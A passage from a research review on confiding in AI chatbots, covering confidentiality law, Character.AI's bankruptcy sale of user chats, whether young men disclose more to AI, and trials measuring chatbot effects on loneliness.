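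This combination can be rational. A man may not care whether an engineer in California reads about his marriage, as long as his wife does not. Judgement by someone close is immediate and easy to picture, whereas a leak or a lawsuit is remote and involves strangers. People's comfort may therefore depend far more on which people they know might find out than on how many others could.

Some users may also not know what happens to their data. Among the young French respondents, 56% told Ipsos BVA that AI could be trusted at least partly to keep what they say secret, but only 32% said they knew what happens to the information. The share who said they knew was 46% in Germany and Ireland and 37% in Sweden, according to CNIL's *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026). Nobody checked whether respondents' answers matched what they actually knew.

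### What confidentiality the law provides

A licensed therapist in the United States owes patients confidentiality under state law and professional rules, and usually under HIPAA, the federal law on health privacy. A therapist who gossips about a patient can lose their licence. Patients also have a legal privilege that limits what a court can force a therapist to reveal. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts must respect this privilege for what patients tell licensed psychotherapists during treatment.

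The duty has exceptions. Therapists must report suspected child abuse, and many states require or allow them to break confidence when a patient seriously threatens another person. They can also start the hospital admission process that Elon's respondent feared. Therapists protect information better than chatbot companies do, but they are also more likely to step in, which a patient may find uncomfortable even when it keeps them safe.

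A chatbot company has no equivalent professional duty. HIPAA mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it does not normally apply to a consumer chatbot. The company must obey general consumer and privacy law and follow its own privacy policy, which it can usually rewrite. European law is stricter, because it gives health information special protection and lets people request deletion in many circumstances, but it does not impose a therapist's professional duty on the company. A friend has no professional duty of confidentiality either, and a court can make a friend testify, but a friend does not usually have a complete transcript of what was said.

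Users may expect more protection when the chatbot plays a professional. A character called "therapist" can sound like one without having any of a therapist's legal duties. In 2025, a coalition of campaign groups complained to the attorneys general and licensing boards of all 50 states that character-based platforms were impersonating mental health providers (Consumer Federation of America, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation*, 2025).

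Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in July 2025 that a court could require OpenAI to produce users' conversations. He argued that people who talk to an AI should have the kind of protection they have with a therapist, doctor or lawyer. American courts had not recognised this protection, which some call "AI privilege", by early 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided that February, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney–client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and partly because the defendant could not reasonably expect the exchanges to stay confidential. The case was about legal research, but the reasoning about confidentiality could apply equally to someone who had confided in a chatbot about an affair.

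### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how a private conversation can become a company asset. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), users talk to its characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), sought to sell or license all or most of its assets.

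Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the planned sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The chats included conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. They came with users' profiles and IP addresses, which can help identify people, and with the risk scores the company had given users it flagged. A user who chose a chatbot to avoid being labelled by a professional could therefore still have been given a risk score.

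Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale; *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) names them all. Constantin reports that they cited the privacy policy's statement, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and argued that a new owner could use the chats however it liked, without following that policy or honoring users' deletion requests. US bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal information that would break a company's privacy policy, but a court can still approve one after a hearing.

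The likely buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, did not exist when users wrote their messages. It was formed on 13 November, and Character.AI chose it the next day to make the opening bid. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved this on condition that Character.AI reveal the company's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. The sale agreement depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent from users, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, and the agreement's promises about users' privacy were to end once the sale closed.

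Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid that Character.AI valued at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Of this, $24.7 million was cash, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026). Character.AI said user data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Excluding minors' data meets part of the states' objection, but adults' chats remain in the sale. The court is due to decide at a hearing on 7 and 8 December whether the sale goes ahead (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*).

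Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that families "never imagined those conversations could be auctioned off to the highest bidder". That may be true of many children, though Elon's results suggest that plenty of adults already doubt that their chats are private. The new owner may look after the data well. But users judged the risk of confiding when they wrote their messages, without being able to know who would eventually hold them.

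A company can also find new uses for what people confide without a sale. In a separate lawsuit, Kentucky accuses Character.AI of "retroactively repurposing user data" to adjust its language model, according to Mondaq. The state's complaint, quoted by The Record, also describes the product as technology that "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions". If these allegations are true, the qualities that made users comfortable also helped the company gather material for its product.

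## Whether young men confide in AI more readily

Many people believe that young men in particular find it easier to open up to an AI than to another person. This belief combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

1. Young men use AI for personal matters more than young women do.
2. Young men disclose more to AI than to people.
3. The gap in favour of AI is wider for young men than for young women.

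Only the third claim would make men a special case. Young men might use AI more for personal matters because they use it more for everything, and they might tell it more than they tell people, just as everyone else does.

The third claim could also be true if the other two were false. Suppose men rate their willingness to disclose at 5 out of 10 for both an AI and a friend, while women give the AI 5 and the friend 6. Men are then no more willing to confide in the AI than women are, and no more willing to confide in it than in a friend. But the AI still compares better with a friend among men, because women prefer the friend and men have no preference.

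### Use for personal matters

The best evidence that boys use AI more for personal matters comes from the United States. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. Among the Americans, 35% of boys and 26% of girls frequently used chatbots to express thoughts and feelings, and 39% of boys and 24% of girls frequently did so for companionship. Boys also asked for personal advice more often on every topic, and 46% of boys and 33% of girls thought a chatbot could serve as a friend.

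But American boys also used chatbots more than girls did for most other purposes. The gap was nine points for expressing feelings and eight for doing research (65% of boys and 57% of girls). It was 15 points for companionship and 17 for creating content such as images (45% and 28%). Boys' greater personal use may therefore be part of a general enthusiasm for chatbots. It may also be mainly American, since Bickham and colleagues found few significant gender differences in Brazil or France.

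Girls and young women are more likely than boys and young men to ask chatbots for help with distress. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of the females, 25% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and the overall figures imply about 14% of males had. After adjusting for age, ethnicity, location and recent conversations with a doctor about mental health, the odds were 2.1 times as high for females. The data were compatible with a ratio from 1.4 to 3.2, so the size of the difference is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear.

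The difference may be recent. The same team surveyed 1,058 people of the same ages in early 2025 and found no significant difference between the sexes (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). Fewer respondents had asked AI for such advice then (13%, compared with 19% in November), so the team could also have missed a real difference.

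Other surveys show little difference or point in opposite directions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of American teenagers had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and that boys and girls generally used chatbots for the same kinds of task. In the 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers mentioned earlier, 31% of boys and 25% of girls had never used an AI companion, according to *72% of U.S. teens have used AI companions, study finds*. Among adults, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* counted 30% of men and 24% of women online as companion users, including those who used AI only for entertainment.

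In the largest sample, 2.7% of 24,132 students in England had used AI for mental health support in the past year (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026, *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*). Trans and gender-diverse students had about twice the odds of doing so, but the researchers did not list boys or girls among the groups with significantly higher use. The schools had volunteered and were mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, so the sample is less representative than its size suggests.

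The different questions may explain much of the conflict. McBain and colleagues asked about advice in moments of distress, whereas Bickham and colleagues asked about venting and company. A boy who chats to a character every evening because he is bored might answer yes to the question about company and no to the one about advice, since he might not think of the conversation as help. The samples also differ. McBain's and McClain's teams used panels recruited from random samples of households, which makes their results a better guide to the country as a whole.

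Most of this evidence concerns teenagers, and men in their twenties may behave differently. Personal use seems to be more common among people in their twenties than among teenagers. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that about 20% of young American adults, men and women combined, say they get emotional support from chatbots.

### What young men tell AI and what they tell people

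*Boys and Bots* (2026) gives the most direct figure on boys' preferences. It was published by Male Allies UK, which encourages men to support gender equality at work. For the report, the polling company Research Without Barriers put 11 questions to 1,018 boys aged 12 to 16 in an online survey in January 2026. Of these boys, 36% sometimes preferred speaking to AI over friends and family, rising to 43% among 16-year-olds. In the same survey, 43% said they used chatbots because the conversation feels easy and they can ask questions without embarrassment.

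Because the question included the words "at times", a boy who once chose to ask a chatbot about a rash rather than his mother could truthfully say yes, even if he tells her nearly everything else. The question also measured preference rather than how much boys disclose. The survey included no girls, so it cannot show whether boys differ from girls.

Male Allies UK drew stronger conclusions than its data allow. It wrote that many boys "are shifting away from real-world interactions", but a single survey cannot show a change over time. The 85% of boys it reported as having had a conversation with a chatbot also include boys who only know someone who has.

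The military research by Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) comes closer to measuring what men disclose. Most participants were men, and, as described earlier, those just back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on an anonymous health form. The anonymous form carried no risk to their careers, so the conversation itself probably contributed to the extra disclosure. The virtual interviewer was designed to build rapport, and an interview gives people more room than a form to mention a symptom they are unsure about.

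However, the research had no human interviewer for comparison, and too few women took part to show whether men responded more strongly than women to the virtual interviewer.

Most teenagers still have a person they go to with their problems. Cox (2026), in *A Digital Divide in American Adolescence*, reports that 40% of American teenagers usually turn first to their mother with a personal problem, 24% to a friend and 6% to their father, while 10% say they have nobody. In England, Okechukwu and colleagues found that 92% of the students who used AI for mental health support had also used another source. These surveys did not measure how much young people disclosed to each source, so the claim that young men disclose more to AI than to the people close to them remains largely untested.

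### Whether the gap is wider for men

Women disclose slightly more than men to other people. In 1992 Kathryn Dindia and Mike Allen combined 205 studies, covering 23,702 participants, and found a difference of *d* = 0.18, which means that about 57% of women disclose more than the average man. The popular image of men as unable to talk about their feelings greatly exaggerates this difference.

The difference between men and women in how much they disclosed was also larger when the listener was a woman. With friends, parents and spouses, women disclosed more than men, whether researchers observed the conversations or used questionnaires. With strangers, women disclosed more when researchers observed them, but in questionnaires men and women reported disclosing about the same amount.

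Men do not seem much more willing than women to disclose to a chatbot. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study of companion users' chat histories mentioned earlier, reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. On a questionnaire about willingness to disclose, men scored 0.07 standard deviations higher than women after adjustment for age, relationship status, size of social network and length of use. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.27), and the data were compatible with men scoring anywhere from 0.05 lower to 0.19 higher. Men were also no more likely than women to give companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot.

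This is evidence against men being much more willing than women to confide in chatbots, but AI could still compare better with people for men than for women. That would be true if women disclose more to people than men do and both disclose equally to a chatbot, as in the example of the friend.

Combining the results in this way has two problems. Zhang and colleagues used a questionnaire, and Dindia and Allen found that men and women already give similar answers on questionnaires about disclosure to strangers, so the equal scores may have nothing to do with AI. Everyone in the newer study had also chosen to use Character.AI, so the sample left out men and women who would never talk to a chatbot.

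A direct test would randomly assign men and women to confide in either an AI or a person, then compare the difference between partners across the sexes. It would need a large sample. Suppose that the usual 0.18 difference disappears completely with AI. With *n* people in each of the four groups, the standard error (the typical amount by which chance shifts the estimate) is 2/√*n* standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

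0.18 = 2.8 × 2/√*n*, which gives *n* ≈ 970.

That is about 3,900 people in total, roughly four times as many as in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. A smaller experiment that finds no difference between men and women would be weak evidence on whether men are a special case.

### Norms, confidants and therapy

There is evidence that men learn to deal with problems alone, have fewer people to confide in, and are less likely to have therapy. People who think men confide in AI more readily usually give these as the reasons, but there is much less evidence that they lead men to AI.

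Self-reliance seems to discourage men from seeking help. Joel Wong and colleagues (2017) pooled 78 samples and found that men who conformed more to traditional masculine norms tended to have somewhat worse mental health and less favourable attitudes to psychological help. Self-reliance was one of the norms most consistently linked with poor mental health. A chatbot might suit self-reliant men because consulting it feels more like looking something up than asking for help.

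If so, men might be especially likely to keep their use of AI secret. McBain and colleagues found that 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, but males were not significantly more likely than females to have kept it to themselves. The sample included only 57 male users, so this is a weak test.

The evidence on confidants is mixed. In *Can AI Fix the "Male Loneliness Epidemic"?*, a student's review of research for the Digital Wellness Lab, Schwartz reports that 95% of teenage girls and 85% of teenage boys have a close friend they can confide in. Cox found that 28% of girls and 20% of boys turned first to a friend with a personal problem.

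Having fewer confidants does not necessarily make boys lonelier. Schwartz notes that men and women report similar levels of loneliness, and *Loneliness, isolation and social connection among boys and young men in England*, a UK government review, found that a small minority felt lonely often or always. In Cox's survey, boys aged 13 to 15 were the group most satisfied with how many friends they had, at 66%, compared with half of girls aged 16 and 17.

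People with few close relationships seem more willing to confide in chatbots, whatever their sex. Zhang and colleagues found that people whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller were 0.10 standard deviations more willing to disclose. Even if young men's networks were 0.2 standard deviations smaller than young women's, this would predict a difference in willingness of only 0.02 standard deviations. A lack of confidants may explain why some people turn to AI, but it could explain very little of any difference between the sexes.

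Young men use therapy less than young women. *Digital companions* (Arvidsson, 2026) cites research showing that men aged 18 to 25 account for less than 30% of referrals to the National Health Service's psychological therapies, presumably among people of that age. They are unlikely to need less help, since men in England and Wales are about three times as likely as women to die by suicide.

The surveys suggest that people who use AI for support have more contact with professionals than other people do, which is evidence against the idea that AI mainly attracts people who avoid professional help. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had 1.9 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice. In England, 46% of the students who used AI for support had also used formal services.

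Distress probably leads people to try several kinds of help at once. This could also explain why young women, who seek help more often in general, ask chatbots for it more often. But Okechukwu and colleagues found 52 students who relied on AI alone, about 8% of those who used AI for support. There were too few of them to analyse who they were.

### Differences among young men

Young men also differ widely in how they relate to AI. Arvidsson, a student at Durham University, surveyed 401 UK men aged 18 to 25, recruited mostly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Twelve statements, such as "I think of my AI as something like a companion or friend", measured relational use, or treating AI as a social presence. Five more measured instrumental use, or treating it as a tool.

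Men with higher relational scores were slightly lonelier (*r* = 0.18). The link was a little stronger after Arvidsson adjusted for how often they used AI, with a relational score one standard deviation higher going with loneliness 0.24 standard deviations higher. Frequency of use on its own had no link with loneliness. Relational use was not significantly linked with lower wellbeing, although a weak link remains possible.

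Men who used AI more instrumentally tended to be less lonely (*r* = −0.22) and to have slightly better wellbeing (*r* = 0.14). These results are less reliable because men's answers to the five statements were not very consistent with one another. One of the statements was "I do not have any particular attachment to a specific AI", which is nearly the opposite of relational use. The instrumental score may therefore partly measure a lack of attachment rather than a practical way of using AI.

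Relational use correlated most strongly with hostile sexism (0.44), meaning openly negative or adversarial views of women, and with a sense of entitlement (0.35). Hostile sexism alone accounted for about 19% of the variation in relational use, compared with about 3% for loneliness.

Arvidsson suggests that AI may appeal to men who want a companion they can control and who is unlikely to reject or challenge them. But talking to a compliant chatbot might also encourage such attitudes, or online communities might promote both the attitudes and chatbot use. The pattern could also arise because some people are more inclined to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations, and without women in the sample it cannot show whether the pattern is specific to men.

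Relational use is also not a measure of disclosure. A man who regards ChatGPT purely as a tool might tell it every detail of his divorce, and one who spends hours with an AI girlfriend might reveal nothing about himself.

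## Relief after a conversation and loneliness after a month

Momentary relief is an improvement in mood or a drop in loneliness just after a conversation. Researchers measure it by asking people how they feel right now, before and after a chat. Lasting loneliness is how lonely a person is in general, over days or weeks. To track it, researchers ask people how often they lack company or feel left out, then ask again weeks later.

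People can feel relief every day without becoming less lonely. Suppose a woman scores 50 on a 100-point loneliness scale before her evening chat with an AI and 44 after it. Her score after four weeks depends on what happens between the chats.

| Between one chat and the next | Day 1, before and after | Day 28, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All the relief wears off | 50, then 44 | 50, then 44 |
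| Half a point of the relief lasts | 50, then 44 | 36.5, then 30.5 |
| All the relief wears off and her loneliness rises by 0.2 points | 50, then 44 | 55.4, then 49.4 |

In every row, she feels six points better after each chat and could honestly say that it helps. The last row might describe someone whose chats gradually replace phone calls to her sister. A study that only compares scores before and after one chat cannot distinguish these cases. Relief that wears off can still be worth having, as with a painkiller, but it does not make a person less lonely in general.

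### Relief within the hour

The best-known evidence of relief is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a set of studies by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues that the Journal of Consumer Research published in 2026. The researchers found that 19.5% of App Store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. Of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness, 89% were positive, compared with 64% of the rest. This suggests that some lonely people like the app, but disappointed users may have deleted it without writing a review.

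In their main experiment, in April 2023, participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, spent 15 minutes on one activity. Some chatted with "Jessie", a talkative companion that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Others chatted with Jessie believing it was a person, chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after.

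| Activity | Participants | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot clearly reduced loneliness more than doing nothing did, partly because sitting alone for 15 minutes made people lonelier. The other comparisons are less certain. The journal version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes the chatbot's effect as "on par only with" that of talking to a person. But the averages and test statistics in the working paper imply that the difference between the two has a margin of error of about 6.6 points either way, almost as large as the relief. By the same calculation, chance could explain the chatbot's 3.7-point advantage over YouTube.

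The groups were small because about half of the 601 people recruited failed a comprehension check, and the researchers excluded them. Most of them had got one confusing question wrong, and the results held when the researchers included them again. The row for the chatbot posing as a person is the least reliable. Only 37% of that group believed they were talking to a human, and the researchers excluded the rest, so the remaining people may have been unusually trusting.

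The human partner was also easy to outperform. The partner was another paid participant with no particular reason to be kind, whereas Jessie had instructions to be interesting and talk at length.

People in the chatbot group felt less lonely and disconnected afterwards than they had expected, predicting an average of 44 on a combined measure and reporting 34. People who talked to a stranger predicted their feelings fairly accurately. Some of the chatbot's effect may therefore have been pleasant surprise, which would have worn off as people got used to capable chatbots.

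In *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting*, Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) report a newer experiment that randomly assigned 297 people to a human conversation, a chatbot conversation or a control condition. The human conversation reduced loneliness more than the chatbot conversation did. Both lowered heart rate variability, which the researchers interpret as a physical strain of engaging with someone. They argue that talking to a person brings more benefit for that strain. Their result does not contradict the earlier one, whose margin of error was wide enough to include a sizeable human advantage.

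De Freitas and colleagues attribute much of the relief to feeling heard, the sense that the chatbot received a person's messages with attention, understanding and respect. To test this, they compared an empathetic companion with a helpful assistant that showed no empathy and a bot that could perform only basic tasks. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the companion reduced loneliness most, the assistant reduced it slightly and the basic bot had no effect. Feeling heard accounted for more of the relief than the chatbot's performance, such as how well it kept track of the conversation.

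The differences between the bots are good evidence that the manner of a reply matters, because participants were randomly assigned to a bot. The role of feeling heard is less certain, because researchers can make a bot warmer but cannot directly assign people to feel heard. Someone whose mood improved for another reason may later judge the conversation to have been attentive.

*Emotional support through AI* (Hu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people get more relief from venting to a listener they believe is human, as might be expected if feeling heard matters. Of the 279 participants, some believed they were venting to a chatbot and others to a person. An AI wrote the replies for both groups, and the researchers lightly edited those from the supposed person to make them more convincing. Stress and loneliness fell and people felt more supported, by similar amounts in both groups.

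With about 140 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.23 standard deviations, so the experiment rules out a large effect of the label but not a small one. The German experiment described earlier found that an AI label made people feel less close to their partner. Both results could be true, since a person can feel calmer after venting to someone they don't feel close to.

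Everyone in Hu and colleagues' experiment received replies, so the experiment cannot show how much of the relief came from the replies themselves. Hu's earlier experiment compared venting to a chatbot with writing in a journal. According to SMU's *When No One's Around to Listen*, the chatbot was better at reducing agitated feelings such as anger, but not at reducing loneliness or making people feel supported. Much of the fall in loneliness in the newer experiment may therefore have come from putting the problem into words.

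### Why daily relief may not add up

In April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues asked one group to chat for 15 minutes a day for a week with an improved Jessie, which used GPT-4 and remembered details from earlier conversations. A control group only answered questions about loneliness each day. The researchers present the results as evidence that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness" over a week. The results support this in the sense that average loneliness was lower after the chat than before it on all seven days, with an average of 36.6 before and 30.7 after.

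But the relief does not seem to have accumulated. After chatting, people were 5.9 points less lonely than before the chat and about 5.5 points less lonely than the control group. So they must have started each conversation about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. This is close to the first row of the table at the start of the section.

Loneliness fell gradually over the week among the chatbot users, but it fell at least as fast in the control group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily survey may itself have felt caring. Without the control group, the whole decline could have looked like Jessie's effect. More people dropped out of the chatbot group than the control group (23% compared with 14%), probably because chatting took about 20 minutes a day and the control survey took less than two. If those who left were the ones who found Jessie tedious, the results from those who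 stayed would overstate its effect.

A week may be too short for relief to build into anything more. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), published in a psychology journal in 2026, Li and four colleagues followed 296 first-semester university students for two weeks. They randomly assigned each student to text another new student, text a chatbot called Sam or write a one-sentence journal entry every day. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions to "listen actively and show empathy", according to 404 Media. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether their partner was Sam or a person.

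The students who texted a peer finished about 9% less lonely. That percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on whether a questionnaire's scale starts at 0 or at 20, so comparing the groups is more useful. A columnist in the Catalan newspaper Ara notes that loneliness fell somewhat in all three groups, but that texting Sam helped about as much as writing the journal. Only the peer group improved clearly more than that.

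Users of the chatbot Sam felt better after their conversations, and Sam's messages showed more empathy than the human partners' messages, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). In the experiments on single conversations, a more empathetic bot brought more relief. Over two weeks, however, the human partners eased loneliness more than Sam did despite showing less empathy, which suggests that something besides sympathetic replies helped.

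Li and colleagues' explanation is that users cannot support a chatbot in return. A student who helps a classmate through a bad week has done something useful and has reason to think she matters to him, but nobody can help Sam in this way. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by preventing some of the human pairs from helping each other. Another possible explanation is that a classmate can become a friend. Two new students can sit together in a lecture, complain about the same canteen or introduce each other to people they might like.

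The human pairs in the experiment met briefly before they began texting, so they had slightly richer contact than the students who used the chatbot. The meeting may have reassured them or given them something to talk about, so the result may not apply to strangers who only ever exchange messages. This matters less to a university deciding whether to pair up its new students, since it could easily include such a meeting.

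In a longer trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The games were a good comparison because they also involved typing alone at a screen and offered something new each day. Compliance, which the researchers checked with time-stamped screenshots, was unusually high at 6.6 days a week in both groups. About 15% of participants dropped out.

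Replika made no significant difference to loneliness or to social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their relationships and how much they feel they belong. After one week and after two, Replika users reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game players did, averaging about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale, but the difference had gone by the end of the third week. Chatting may have reminded people of the company they lacked, but it may also have made them more willing to seek it.

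Participants' impressions were a poor guide to these outcomes. People who attributed more human qualities to Replika were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships (correlations between 0.61 and 0.71), but they did not score significantly higher on the social health questionnaire. They may have noticed benefits that the questionnaire did not detect, or assumed that a companion they liked must be good for them.

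For security reasons, the researchers also asked Replika users not to share sensitive information, so the trial tested companionship more than confiding.

### A month of assigned conversations

The largest trial had people discuss the personal matters that Guingrich and Graziano's participants had to hold back. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, recruited French adults from an online survey panel and randomly assigned half of them to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 12,365 people took part, more than ten times as many as in any of the trials described so far.

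According to the trial's French-language *Questionnaire*, participants could choose any AI tool, talk for as long as they liked, and discuss their day, feelings, goals, worries or anything else in their private lives. People who had never used AI could watch a short video showing how. Control participants were not asked to talk to an AI, but they also noted each day whether they had talked to one about something personal.

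After four weeks, the people assigned to talk to an AI were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. They also felt more depressed and ate dinner alone more often. The study measured depression by asking people to rate how depressed they had felt the day before, from 0 to 10, so the result does not mean that more of them had become clinically depressed.

#### How large the effects might be

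The abstract calls the effects "consistently adverse" but does not give their size, and a trial this large can detect very small differences. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*) calculated in their preregistered plan that if about 8,000 people finished, as they expected, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. That is 0.6 of a point on the 20-item loneliness scale if the standard deviation is 10. Even an adverse effect that small would contradict the claim that chatbots cure loneliness.

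The main analysis compares everyone assigned to the conversations with everyone in the control group, whether or not they did as asked (an intention-to-treat analysis). This keeps the comparison fair, because people who follow instructions for a month may differ from people who don't, but it makes the effect of the conversations look smaller. If the instruction led 60% of the group to start talking to an AI and made no difference to the rest, an average effect of 0.06 would mean an effect of 0.10 among that 60%.

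The researchers never saw the conversations, so they relied on participants to keep an honest count of the days they complied and report it at the end. Participants earned their bonus for finishing and reporting a number, whatever it was, so they had little reason to exaggerate. Fréget and colleagues say the assignment "substantially" raised people's use of AI for emotional and social purposes, which suggests that many did take part.

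The researchers planned for 20% of participants to drop out. Dropout matters most if it differs between the groups, as it did in the week-long study of Jessie. If an extra 5% of the AI group left, and they had been one standard deviation less lonely than average, their departure would make the remaining group look about 0.05 standard deviations lonelier. In a pilot with 1,000 people, assignment did not affect who dropped out. The plan also included Lee bounds, which remove the most or least lonely people from the group with less dropout to see how far the result could shift.

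#### Four mechanisms set out in advance

Before they had any results, Fréget and colleagues described two ways the conversations might affect people's feelings. Under the support mechanism, talking helps people organise their thoughts and get useful responses, so they become less lonely and more satisfied with their lives. Under the rumination mechanism, talking daily about private worries keeps people's attention on their problems without resolving them, so they feel no better or worse.

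The researchers treated contact with other people separately. AI could complement human contact, if calming down with a chatbot makes it easier to see friends, or replace it, if the chatbot becomes the more convenient option and people put less effort into their relationships. They added that a chatbot might deepen a grievance by taking the user's side in a quarrel. They asked participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how far the AI had sided with them rather than with the other people in the conflict.

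The results fit rumination and substitution better than support and complement, but they do not show that either process took place. The questionnaire did not measure how much time people spent dwelling on their problems. Each process can also lead to the other, since someone who ruminates may cancel dinner with a friend, and eating alone leaves more time to ruminate. In an interview with Osmonbekov, Fréget combined the two explanations, saying that an AI conversation may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

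A third possibility is that the daily self-examination, more than the AI, caused the effect. The trial asked only one group to examine their private lives every day for a month, and a daily diary might have had the same effect. Pennebaker and Beall's students felt worse at first. In Li's experiment, the chatbot did about as well as a journal, as one would expect if the daily reflection mattered more than Sam's replies. Adding a diary group to the month-long trial would have helped separate the effect of the AI from that of the task.

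Osmonbekov also reports that participants enjoyed their AI conversations. The questionnaire asked people who had had personal conversations with an AI to rate how pleasant these were, from 0 to 10. It did not ask whether they went better than a conversation with a human would have, though Osmonbekov writes that participants thought so. Even without that comparison, it is striking that people rated the conversations as pleasant while their loneliness rose. This matches the last row of the table at the start of this section.

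### Assigned use and chosen use

Most people who confide in a chatbot do so because they want to, often at a particular moment. The French participants had to say something personal every day, even when nothing was wrong. A man who turns to ChatGPT after an argument with his brother may benefit in a way he would not from a daily appointment to discuss his feelings.

The trial also measured the effect on people who talked to an AI because they were instructed to. Participants who already confided in a chatbot every evening would have done so in either group, so they contribute almost nothing to the result. The findings apply most directly to proposals to get more people to use AI for company, such as a doctor recommending it to lonely patients, and much less to people who sought it out on their own.

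There is some evidence that choice affects how people judge the support they get. In Shi and colleagues' five-minute conversations, people rated the AI's support as better than the human's only if they had said beforehand that they would rather talk to an AI. Studies that assign people to a chatbot may therefore understate its benefits for those who like it.

This does not show that choosing to use a chatbot reduces lasting loneliness. Shi and colleagues measured people's opinions of a short conversation, and De Freitas's week-long study shows that relief after a conversation can be a poor guide to how people feel the next day. The preference for an AI was also not randomly assigned, so people who had it may differ in other ways, such as how much they dislike talking to strangers.

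People who choose AI for emotional support tend to be lonelier to begin with. In France, 40% of them said they always or often felt lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else, according to CRÉDOC, a French institute that studies living conditions. They were also more socially active than other people, which doesn't fit the idea that they talk to chatbots because they never see anyone. They might have more to gain than the average participant in the French trial, or be more prone to the rumination that Fréget and colleagues describe. The study reported by Hedrih (2026) spent a year following people who chose to use chatbots. This avoids the artificiality of assigning people to use them, but without random assignment it is harder to separate the chatbots' effects from differences that already existed between people.

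Researchers can also study chosen use by blocking access to AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants on their computers, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely relative to the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after the longer block ended, when participants could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

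Loneliness rose when people added AI in the French trial and fell when people gave it up in Zhao and colleagues' trial, but the two trials concern very different uses. About 84% of Zhao and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the loss of a confidant probably does not explain why they became less lonely.

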